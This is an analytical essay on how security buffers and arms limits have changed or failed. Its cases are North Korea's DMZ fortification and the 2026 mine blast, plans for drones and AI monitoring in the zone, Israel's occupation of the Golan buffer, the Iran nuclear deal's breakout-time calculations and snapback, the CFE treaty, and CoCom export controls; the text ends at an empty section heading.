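Michael Bosack, deputy secretary of the UN Command's armistice commission until November 2025, doesn't think North Korea's border reinforcement violates the armistice. In June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's border reinforcement move not violation of armistice* (2026), he described the work as "construction and maintenance" and wrote that he had seen no evidence of hostile intent during his time at the commission. He pointed out that the South also plants mines and builds fences on its side. He expects the barriers to reduce unauthorised crossings in the long run, despite the political friction.

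The South Korean military called the same work a "clear violation". The UN Command took a middle position, saying that such measures do not "automatically constitute" violations. The armistice forbids hostile acts in the zone, so the dispute depends largely on whether a fence or a minefield counts as one.

Bosack is right that neither side has kept the zone empty. The South Korean military estimated in 2020 that the zone contained 380,000 mines, and South Korean forces had laid some of them after the armistice to stop infiltrators. A military official told Bahk that the South has laid no new mines there in response to the North's campaign.

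The case against Bosack is more about distance than law. Local media reported fences 80 to 90 metres from the line and land cleared for mines only 5 to 10 metres from it. Yoo Ji-hoon of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses warned that building so close could shrink the buffer in practice, even though its official width stays the same. Building at the line also brings soldiers back to it, and they can stray across. South Korea's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korean troops crossed about 20 times in August 2026 and about 30 times in September. South Korean soldiers have responded to crossings with warning broadcasts and warning shots.

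Both arguments could be correct for different periods. A finished fence might well keep North Korean soldiers and defectors away from the line, as Bosack expects, but construction makes a clash more likely and will continue for about two more years. His argument also fits some structures better than others. An anti-tank barrier would obstruct a North Korean invasion as well as a South Korean one, whereas a military road makes it easier to bring troops forward.

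### The mine blast of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, South Korean soldiers were clearing a path in the western part of the zone so the UN Command could investigate suspected North Korean mines. A mine exploded as they were withdrawing, and a second went off during the rescue. Three soldiers were wounded, two seriously.

Investigators found a working North Korean mine nearby. On 30 September the UN Command announced that the mine lay south of the line and that an armistice violation had occurred. On 5 October the South Korean military went further and concluded that North Korean mines had caused the explosions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea clears DMZ minefield after investigation finds North Korea behind blast* describes the military's evidence. GPS readings put both craters and the unexploded mine about 10 metres south of the line. Fragments from the soldiers' bodies matched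 a North Korean mine recovered earlier from a river. The depth and spacing of the mines suggested that soldiers, not a flood, had put them there.

Many news reports attribute the whole conclusion to both bodies, but the UN Command was more cautious. Its deputy commander, Lieutenant General Scott Winter, said on 21 October that the joint inquiry with Seoul was still under way (*UNC deputy commander stresses 'careful, transparent' approach after DMZ mine blast*, The Korea Times, 2026).

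North Korea denied everything and accused Seoul of fabricating the incident. It cannot blame a 10-metre surveying error while denying that the mines are its own, though such an error would be believable where markers are a kilometre apart. South Korea's defence minister also says that nobody disputes the boundary at that spot. Bosack's argument in June doesn't help the North either, because he was defending fences on the North's side of the line.

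South Korean troops destroyed the minefield on 5 October. On 23 October Seoul proposed military talks to confirm the line's location, restore the military hotlines and prevent accidental clashes. ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026) reports that the North had ignored a similar offer in November 2025. This time Seoul also said it was open to including the UN Command.

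The offer had poor prospects. Kim Yo-jong had already dismissed a proposal to communicate about measuring the boundary, and days before the offer a North Korean marshal said his army knew where its border was "better than any others". *N. Korea rejects UN chief's call for inter-Korean dialogue after mine blast* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kim also rejected a call for dialogue from the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, on 10 November. Two days later a South Korean official said North Korea's only new activity in the zone was preparing for loudspeaker broadcasts.

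### Drones and AI in the zone

South Korea is also planning changes that the drafters of the 1953 armistice did not foresee. Its population is falling, its army is shrinking with it, and watching the zone takes many soldiers. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026), a policy brief for GCSP, describes a three-phase plan. First, the army adds drones, robots and remotely controlled guns to support the soldiers. Then most of the soldiers leave and run the machines from a hub in the rear. Finally, the machines operate on their own, and people step in only when something goes wrong. The army has already brought in remotely controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns, and begun using AI software to recognise what appears in the footage from its thousands of cameras.

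A drone can fly over a minefield, cover more ground than a patrol and spare soldiers a dangerous job. If machines replaced the patrols, the zone would be closer to the empty strip that the armistice was meant to create.

Bosack's first concern is that the Korean armistice contains no provisions for uncrewed systems. A patrolling robot is legal if the armistice permits whatever it does not forbid, but a violation if it permits only what it lists, so each side can pick the reading that suits it. North Korea also has reasons to be suspicious of drones. It flew them into the South in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and the South responded to the last incursion by sending its own drones north. In October 2024, South Korean drones dropped leaflets on Pyongyang.

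AI software can also misclassify camera images. North Korean soldiers do manual work in the zone, and on a thermal camera an axe can look like a rifle. Defectors sometimes cross, and the software has to distinguish them from attackers. Suppose the cameras record 2,000 harmless movements a day and the software mistakes 1% of them for an armed intrusion, producing 20 false alarms a day. A human operator can check 20 images, but a gun that fired without human approval could start a battle on its first day.

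Machines can also malfunction dangerously. A drone that loses contact with its operator can drift across the line, and a faulty machine gun can keep firing after the operator releases the trigger. But the only failure of a remotely controlled gun in the zone that Bosack reports was a South Korean weapon that failed to fire during an exchange of fire in May 2020. He also expects each side to match whatever the other installs, which would fill the zone with equipment and leave both less secure.

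He recommends that the parties write any such systems into their agreement before using them, keep a person in control of anything that can use force, and buy equipment designed for monitoring rather than combat. He also advises them to train operators properly and tell the other side what they are deploying and why. He would accept autonomous operation for fixed, unarmed cameras.

This is sensible advice for Ukraine, where there is no zone yet and negotiators could still write the rules. It is much harder to follow in Korea, because North Korea won't discuss where the line is. South Korea will probably have to choose between acting alone and leaving soldiers to do the work. Cameras on its own side would be the easiest part of the plan to justify, and armed drones the hardest.

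### The Golan Heights after Assad

Israel captured most of the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and later annexed it, though most countries do not recognise the annexation. After the October 1973 war, the two states signed a disengagement agreement on 31 May 1974. Israel gave up the parts of Mount Hermon it had seized in that war and about 25 square kilometres that included the town of Quneitra, according to the Albanian-language Mesazhi's *Këshilli i Sigurimit i OKB-së zgjat mandatin paqeruajtës në Lartisë e Golanit*.

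The agreement drew one line for each army and created a demilitarised "area of separation" between the two lines. Behind each line is an "area of limitation", where that side may keep only restricted numbers of troops and weapons. JNS's *UN peacekeeping force along Israel-Syria border renewed for six months* explains that a UN observer force, UNDOF, supervises the areas of separation and limitation. UNDOF has more than 1,200 people, and the Security Council renews its mandate every six months. The arrangement kept the Golan quiet for half a century.

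On 8 December 2024, rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. Israel declared that the 1974 agreement had collapsed, then occupied the buffer zone and other positions, including the Syrian side of Mount Hermon, according to Shorouk News' *سوريا تحذر من انتهاكات إسرائيل جنوبي البلاد وتؤكد تمسكها باتفاق 1974* ("Syria warns of Israeli violations in the south of the country and affirms its commitment to the 1974 agreement"). Netanyahu justified this by saying that Syrian soldiers had abandoned their posts.

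This was a reasonable worry for a few weeks. The agreement relied on a Syrian army on the far side to keep other armed groups away, and in December 2024 nobody knew who would control the area. That worry is a weaker argument for occupying the zone itself, which was never supposed to contain Syrian soldiers, and it is weaker still two years later. Syria's new government, under Ahmed al-Sharaa, has repeatedly committed to the 1974 agreement and demanded that Israel withdraw.

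Israel has since given other reasons for staying. JNS's *UN force in Golan Heights gets six-month extension* reports that Israel intends to hold the zone indefinitely, to counter threats from southern Syria and protect the Druze, a religious minority there. Yet in June 2026 Israel supported renewing the mandate of UNDOF, which exists to supervise the agreement that Israel had declared over.

According to Arab News, a UN commission of inquiry in September 2026 described Israeli military activity inside Syria as increasingly entrenched, listing raids, checkpoints and fixed military infrastructure. The commission said some Israeli actions could amount to war crimes. Syria's state news agency reported that Israeli forces resumed earthworks along a line called "Sufa 53" on 4 October. Four days later, members of the Security Council called on all parties to respect and fully implement the 1974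 agreement, the same agency reported (Ibrahim, 2026, *UN Security Council renews call for full implementation of 1974 disengagement agreement*). The earthworks were still under way in early December.

Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said in August that talks with Israel on a new deal had nearly succeeded before the Iran war interrupted them. The plan was to have security zones near the border and a buffer zone that only the UN could enter, according to Ynet's *Syria says Israel security talks could resume soon despite ‘no trust’* (2026). American mediators brought the two sides together in Jordan on 23 August, days after Israel had bombed a Syrian airbase.

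By mid-November they had agreed on most of the terms, according to American participants who spoke to Elizabeth Tsurkov, a researcher on Syria. In an analysis for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, summarised by the Arabic-language news site Arab 48, she wrote that Netanyahu insisted on keeping land that amounts to less than 1% of Syria, and that the occupation had become a goal in itself rather than a bargaining chip. Tsurkov openly criticises his policy, so her account of his motives needs more caution than her report on the terms. On 4 December Israeli troops were still in what Fabian (2026), in *IDF*, called the military's "security zone" in southern Syria.

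### Changed aims and a vanished government

In Korea both governments survived, but North Korea changed its aims. It has not needed to renounce the armistice, because it can build a permanent border in small steps. Whether each step violates the armistice is debatable, and none so far has seemed worth a war to Seoul. On the Golan, the Syrian government collapsed within days, and Israel acted before anyone knew what would replace it. A change of government does not normally end a treaty, but it can remove the people who had been complying with it.

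Assad's fall explains why Israel moved in when it did, but not why it was still there in late 2026, when the government in Damascus accepted the old rules and wanted a security deal. The more likely explanation is that Israel's aims had changed too, and that it now preferred its own soldiers to UN observers and Syrian promises. Syria could not force it out. Sharaa said in July that his government was avoiding confrontation and asking other countries to press Israel instead, as Al-Monitor's *Syria president tells Al Jazeera his country seeks security deal with Israel* (2026) reports.

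Because the cases differ, the parties might repair the zones in different ways. Israel and Syria have apparently agreed on most of a text, which a different Israeli government could sign. The Koreas have not begun to negotiate. For talks to start, Kim would have to agree to meet a state he has declared an enemy and discuss a line he regards as settled.

### What does a zone do once practice has changed?

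Under the Korean armistice, the UN Command can still investigate incidents, control entry to the southern half of the demilitarized zone and rule on violations, and it talks to the North Korean army twice a day. Without the agreement, the mine explosion would have been purely a dispute between Seoul and Pyongyang. These procedures did not get anyone an apology, but they let both armies exchange messages after an explosion that could have led to shooting.

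The zone now gives less warning of an attack, because after about 30 crossings in a month, one more is hardly evidence that an attack is coming. Bosack cites Fortna for the claim that demilitarised zones can cut the risk of renewed war by 90%. Fortna's data are too old to show how much of that protection remains when there are fences at the line and crossings are routine.

Very little of the physical buffer on the Golan is left, because the Israeli army is inside it. The 1974 agreement still gives Syria a legal claim that most governments accept, and it gives negotiators a model, since the draft deal would again leave the buffer to the UN. Other governments can also endorse the agreement without doing much about the occupation. UNDOF was still patrolling in early December, according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. Its mandate was due to expire on 31 December 2026, when the Security Council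 would have to extend it again or withdraw the observers and leave the zone to the Israeli army.

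## How do numerical limits buy warning time, and why were they abandoned?

Satellite photographs show that the Israeli army is inside the Golan buffer. A capability buffer is harder to observe because it consists of time rather than land, so governments have to calculate how much is left.

The best-known example is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal that Iran made in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment, and the others lifted sanctions. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), when the negotiations began, Iran would have needed weeks to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The American negotiators had instructions to extend this period, known as breakout time, to a year and keep it there for a decade or more.

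### Enrichment work

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%. Iran raises the percentage with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many in cascades.

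The unit of effort is the separative work unit (SWU). The standard formula compares the product and waste with the material that went in:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, W and F are the weights of the product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 218 kg of feed and 193 SWU.

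Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235. The share rises to one in 27 at 3.67% enrichment and one in five at 20%, so even reactor fuel has lost most of the unwanted atoms. In The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*, the former inspector Olli Heinonen estimates that reaching 4% takes about 60% of the work needed for weapons grade. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the figure for 20% uranium at about 90%. The deal therefore had to limit Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges.

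### Where the twelve months came from

For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest and least capable model. For 15 years, it could not enrich above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level.

Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work needed for a bomb divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Heinonen assumes that a bomb takes 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which requires about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). He puts an IR-1 centrifuge's output at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, 5,060 machines would need just under 12 months.

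The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* also arrives at 12 months, but from different assumptions. It assumes a 16 kg core and a 20% loss in manufacturing, so Iran would need 20 kg and about 4,000 SWU. At 0.79 SWU a year each, 5,060 machines would produce 3,997 SWU a year. The two estimates agree partly by coincidence, since one assumes both a bigger bomb and better machines.

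Neither calculation includes the 300 kg stockpile. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, enriching 1,053 kg of low-enriched uranium gas for a bomb would take only another 955 SWU. The permitted 300 kg would supply 28% of the uranium for that bomb, and Iran would have to make the other 72% from natural uranium. Using the stockpile would therefore reduce the total work from 4,000 SWU to about 3,130. The table applies the same method to both bombs.

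| Weapons-grade uranium needed | Work, using the 300 kg stockpile | Breakout time at 0.79 SWU per machine | Breakout time at 1 SWU per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 3,130 SWU | 9.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 27 kg | 4,220 SWU | 12.7 months | 10 months |

The US government's estimate of at least 12 months is therefore plausible but towards the long end. These sums leave out the time Iran would need to rearrange its cascades and replace broken machines, which would lengthen the breakout. They also leave out about 1,000 better IR-2m centrifuges, which Iran had to put in storage but did not have to destroy. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) estimates that reinstalling them would cut the breakout time to seven months. At 3.7 SWU each, they would raise Iran's total capacity by almost three-quarters, which supports that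 estimate.

After enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, build the explosive device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association cites former American officials who thought this would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that put the whole process at about two years. But these later steps are easier to hide than a large enrichment plant, so it made sense to measure the buffer by the uranium.

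### Inspectors as the tripwire

A year's warning is useful only if somebody notices the breach early, which was the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The deal, attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz for 15 years. Instruments measured the enrichment level, and electronic seals helped show whether anyone had tampered with equipment.

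The deal gave Iran and the IAEA 14 days to agree on access to sites that Iran had not declared. If they failed, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. The commission needed only five of its eight members to agree, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection by voting together.

Heinonen estimated that inspectors would notice an open breach within two weeks at worst. A concealed one could take three months to detect, because laboratories need at least two months to analyse environmental samples and another month for a second set. A secret plant might stay hidden for much longer. Iran might also exceed a limit a little at a time and argue about each step.

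### How snapback worked

The promised response to a serious breach was the return of UN sanctions. A government that suspected a breach first had to go through a dispute procedure of up to 35 days, unless the parties extended it. It could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions came back automatically.

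The wording reversed the usual effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally have blocked new sanctions, but here a veto would only have defeated the resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. Any Western permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions on its own.

Suppose Iran concealed a breach and inspectors took three months to confirm it. The dispute procedure and the Council's 30 days would take about two more months. That would leave seven of the original 12 months for the sanctions to change Iran's mind, or for other governments to consider force.

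Snapback had two serious weaknesses. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so using the penalty could end the limits it was supposed to protect. Snapback also gave Iran no protection if the United States broke its promises. Iran could complain to the commission and then stop complying, but triggering snapback would only have restored the sanctions against Iran.

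### The decline from 2018 to 2025

The limits took effect in January 2016. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began reimposing American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 Trump's director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still put the breakout time at about 12 months.

Iran then broke the limits in stages. It announced its plan on 8 May 2019 and passed the 300 kg limit on 1 July, according to *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) by JINSA, an American advocacy institute. Iran threatened further steps every 60 days unless the remaining parties compensated it for the American sanctions. By June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5%, and the Arms Control Association estimated its breakout time at three to six months. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2020) found that in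 August 2020, Iran's low-enriched stockpile was more than ten times the limit.

According to The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022), Iran had 331.9 kg of uranium enriched to 20% in gas form in September 2022, and centrifuges that could do 16,600 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year. If enriching uranium for one bomb takes 5,000 SWU, and starting from 20% leaves only a tenth of that work, those centrifuges could have produced enough for a bomb in about 11 days. By mid-2025 Iran also had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further.

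The IAEA reported the breaches, but for years nobody imposed the agreed penalty, the snapback of UN sanctions. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. The Europeans held back, probably because snapback would have ended what remained of the deal.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war, which the United States joined. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In a report described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), the agency said it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the nuclear material at the affected sites.

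France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They objected that Iran had neither resumed full cooperation with the inspectors, nor explained where its uranium was, nor entered direct talks with Washington, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. They also had to act before the resolution containing snapback expired on 18 October. When the Council voted in September, a resolution to keep sanctions lifted got only four votes, so it failed without a veto.

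The sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran responded by halting an inspection agreement it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo earlier that month. Snapback had worked as its drafters intended, but it came six years after the first breaches, when the 12-month buffer was already gone.

### The position in late 2026

American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 began a second war, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and again targeted nuclear sites. In June, Washington and Tehran reached a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire agreement. In November he said the memorandum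 was no longer on the table, as Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ'* reports.

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September for breaking its nuclear obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November a deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met.

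Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence, because that requires knowing how many centrifuges work, how much they produce and how large the stockpile is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA cannot locate the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Bombing may have lengthened the breakout time by destroying centrifuges, and IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that he had seen no repairs at the damaged plants. But if the 60% enriched uranium survived, a fairly small hidden plant could finish enriching it.

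The inspectors may also find it harder to return because Iran associates them with the attacks. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026, and that Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. A tripwire operated by inspectors requires the consent of the state they are watching, and Iran has less reason to consent if it expects an attack to follow their findings.

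Talks had stalled by late November. According to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile and never resume enrichment, but Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if someone broke it two months later and the war resumed.

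### Undone from outside, or flawed from the start?

The Arms Control Association blames the American withdrawal. Its main argument is that Iran was complying when Trump left the deal and broke no major limit for another year. Iran also told the IAEA about its early breaches in advance and chose steps it could reverse, which looks more like bargaining for sanctions relief than a race to a bomb. This argument is strong for 2019 and 2020 but weaker for the years after 2021, when Iran enriched uranium to 60%, far more than a power reactor needs, and talks on restoring the deal failed.

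Critics think the deal would have failed anyway because of its sunset clauses. The Institute for Science and International Security obtained Iran's confidential plan for the later years, under which Iran could start replacing its IR-1s after year ten and have roughly three times its earlier capacity by the end of year 13, in January 2029. The institute estimated that the breakout time would then be four months. But the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* claimed that limits in years 11 to 13 would keep capacity the same. The institute's account is more convincing because it quotes the plan, although its estimate assumes that Iran's newer centrifuges would work well.

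The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* warned that Iran could start stockpiling advanced centrifuges as early as year eight of the deal, giving it a "surge capacity" for when the first limits ended. This somewhat overstates the danger, because until year ten Iran could make these centrifuges only without rotors, the parts that spin.

Critics also objected to what the deal left out, above all limits on Iran's missiles and on its support for armed groups in the region. Missiles are part of a nuclear threat because they could deliver a warhead. But a deal that covered all these subjects would have been much harder to negotiate, and leaving them out did not make the uranium limits less effective.

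The limits failed when they did mainly because of the 2018 withdrawal. The sunset clauses cannot have caused the collapse directly, since no important enrichment limit had expired by then, but they probably made withdrawal easier to defend, because a president who expects a buffer to shrink in a few years gives up less by abandoning it. With full compliance, Iran would have faced the 300 kg and 3.67% limits until 2031, with inspectors in its plants. But the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and these expiry dates are a good reason to doubt that a 12-month buffer would have lasted much longer.

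### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

During the Cold War, NATO's main fear in Europe was a surprise attack by massed Soviet tanks. In November 1990 the 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited the weapons such an attack would need. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each group of states could have 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

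The parties exchanged detailed data every year and inspected each other's bases. A state preparing a large attack would have had to exceed its limits or bring equipment from beyond the Urals, and either would have given its neighbours some warning. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. The Soviet Union gave up a large numerical advantage, which is unusual. Lippert (2025) finds in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that such agreements mostly preserve the existing military balance.

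Norway and Turkey worried that the Soviet Union would move the tanks it was withdrawing from central Europe to their borders. The treaty therefore set lower limits for the flanks, the areas at the northern and southern ends of the old front. The Soviet flanks included the Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts.

### A formula for two blocs

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December. The new states divided the Soviet quota of 13,150 tanks among themselves in 1992, and Russia got about 6,400. It could have only 1,300 tanks and 1,380 armoured combat vehicles in its flank areas. The North Caucasus, which had been well behind the Soviet border in 1990, was now on Russia's border. In December 1994 Russia went to war there against separatists in Chechnya. Russia was over the limits when they took full effect in November 1995.

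In 1996 the parties revised the flank rules, keeping Russia's limits but removing several regions from the area where they applied. From 1999, Russia could have up to 1,800 tanks and 3,700 armoured combat vehicles in the original, larger area. Like Egypt and Israel's changes in Sinai, this revision adjusted the numbers to a new danger without ending the treaty.

NATO's expansion caused a larger problem, because the treaty still counted Poland, Hungary and the other former Soviet allies as part of the eastern group. Their quotas came to 6,850 tanks. By 2004 all of them had joined NATO, so its members had a combined quota of 26,850 tanks, more than four times Russia's. They had far fewer tanks than that, but equal limits for the two groups no longer kept the two sides equal. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had also joined NATO without joining the treaty, so the treaty set no limits on forces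 there.

The parties had already agreed on a solution in 1999, when they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group limits with limits for each country and each territory. But NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia did not fully withdraw them, so the adapted treaty never came into force.

Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, complaining about NATO's expansion and the failure to ratify the new text. It stopped supplying data and accepting inspections. The United States and its allies stopped sharing their treaty data with Russia in 2011. Russia's formal withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members responded by suspending the treaty themselves.

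### Two different failures

The conventional forces treaty had no sunset clause, and it outlived the alliance it was meant to balance by more than 30 years. As that case shows, a permanent limit can stop suiting the circumstances. Nearly all the limits in the Iran deal had expiry dates, but the deal broke down before the important dates arrived. Temporary limits can lose political support because people know they will end.

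In Iran's case the formula still fitted in 2018. The centrifuges worked as the negotiators had expected, and the calculation still gave about 12 months, but the American government had changed its view of whether the limits were worth the sanctions relief. In Europe the formula had become outdated, but that does not fully explain the treaty's end. The parties had written a replacement that suited the new map, then lost it through a dispute over Russian troops in two small countries.

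The immediate losses also differed. Russia was below most of its national limits in 2007, so the main loss at first was information rather than restraint. Iran's limits had restrained a programme that expanded quickly once they were gone.

Neither failure came mainly from a lack of warning. The IAEA reported Iran's growing stockpile for six years, and American intelligence detected the Russian build-up around Ukraine in 2021 without the treaty's inspections. Governments had months or years to respond in both cases but had not agreed on a response they were willing to use.

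## What happened to Cold War controls on computers when their purpose changed?

Unlike Iran, which agreed to limit its centrifuges, the Soviet Union never agreed to limit its computers. So during the Cold War the United States and its allies tried to keep it several years behind by restricting what their companies could sell there. They coordinated these restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 and closed in 1994. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, but the United States kept limiting sales of fast computers to China, Russia and other countries. Between 1992 and 2002 it raised its limit on computer speed almost a thousandfold.

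### A committee without a treaty

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement". No treaty obliged members to follow its decisions, and it could not punish those who ignored them. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen in Paris and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. The United States had some leverage of its own, because the Battle Act of 1951 denied American aid to any country that let strategic goods go to embargoed communist states.

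Cocom kept three unpublished lists, which covered nuclear equipment, weapons, and "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. Computers were on the dual-use list because the same model could run a factory's payroll or help design a warhead. According to *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984), this list caused most of the quarrels. West European governments thought trade with the Soviet bloc made them safer, and the Pentagon thought they were naive.

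CoCom needed unanimity to add an item, remove one or allow an exceptional sale. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, published in 1987, supported this rule for additions but not for removals. A single government could keep an outdated item on the list, and the others might then accept the control formally but barely enforce it. The members argued about computers for ten years before they reached a compromise.

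### A lead measured in years

The controls were meant to deny the Soviet Union strategic technology, or at least delay it significantly. A limit on the speed of exported computers can cause such a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fastest computers double in speed every two years and companies may export only machines with at most a sixteenth of the top speed. Sixteen is four doublings, so a buyer who depends on imports is eight years behind. If the limit stays the same for four years, the buyer falls 12 years behind, but ordinary office machines also become four times faster, and many of them now exceed the limit. The National Academies wanted CoCom to review its lists about every two years instead of every four, because countries outside the committee were learning to make the same goods.

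The compromise on computers came in July 1984. *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, a press report from the time, gives the new ceiling as a "processing data rate" of 48 million bits a second, 50% above the old one. According to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, Defense Department officials treated this number as a "red line", while Commerce Department officials said it only triggered closer scrutiny.

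Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*, reported that Washington no longer required export licences for computers slower than two million bits a second, including the Apple II. Apple had been selling that model since 1977, so the control had applied to it for more than seven years. It probably delayed Soviet access to the technology for less time than that, because Soviet engineers copied the Apple II for their own computer, the Agat.

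### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's most notorious failure involved machine tools. In 1981, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik of Norway began illegally selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and the electronics to control them. The eight machines they supplied could cut ship propellers very precisely. Precisely cut propellers make less noise, and navies find submerged submarines mainly by listening for them.

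The US government said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. It is hard to know how much they contributed, because Soviet designers had other ways to make submarines quieter. Even so, one breach of this kind can do more harm than many illegal sales of computers, because a computer soon becomes obsolete while a machine tool can produce parts for years. Wrubel cites an earlier Defense Department task force that wanted to concentrate controls on manufacturing know-how and key production equipment. The same reasoning applies to present controls on chipmaking machines.

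The sales became public only in 1987, six years after they began. CoCom had no inspectors and could not impose penalties, so its member governments responded separately. The US House of Representatives moved to ban Toshiba products from American military stores. Japan adopted export controls that the National Academies later called far more rigorous.

In January 1988 the allies also met to repair CoCom. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reports that the United States sent its highest-ranking delegate yet to a CoCom meeting, hoping to convince Congress that cooperation would work better than punishing allies. The members tightened enforcement but shortened the list of controlled products. According to *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, the United States had already signalled that it would let the Soviet Union buy most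 16-bit personal computers, such as IBM's PC XT.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. The next year, as Germany prepared to reunify, CoCom let companies request licences for computers of up to 1,000 million bits a second, about 20 times the 1984 ceiling. Tech Monitor reported that Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia would get favourable treatment up to 2,000 million because they had agreed to prevent re-exports. According to Tech Monitor, CoCom also cut its list of dual-use goods by a third and halved the rest a year later. About a third of the original list remained.

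CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that its members could no longer agree on which countries the controls should target. They also write that CoCom's impact became clear when the Eastern bloc collapsed and outsiders saw the "woeful state" of its technology. The state of that technology is weak evidence that the embargo worked, because central planning would probably have held back Soviet computing anyway.

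In July 1996 a larger group of countries, including Russia, completed a replacement called the Wassenaar Arrangement, after the Dutch town where they negotiated it. Its members still set common lists of weapons and dual-use goods by consensus. But the arrangement has no target country, although members informally agree not to arm certain states. Each government decides whether to license a sale, and the others cannot veto it. A government that refuses to license a sensitive export tells the group within 60 days, but another member may then sell the same product to the same buyer.

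### The American speed limit

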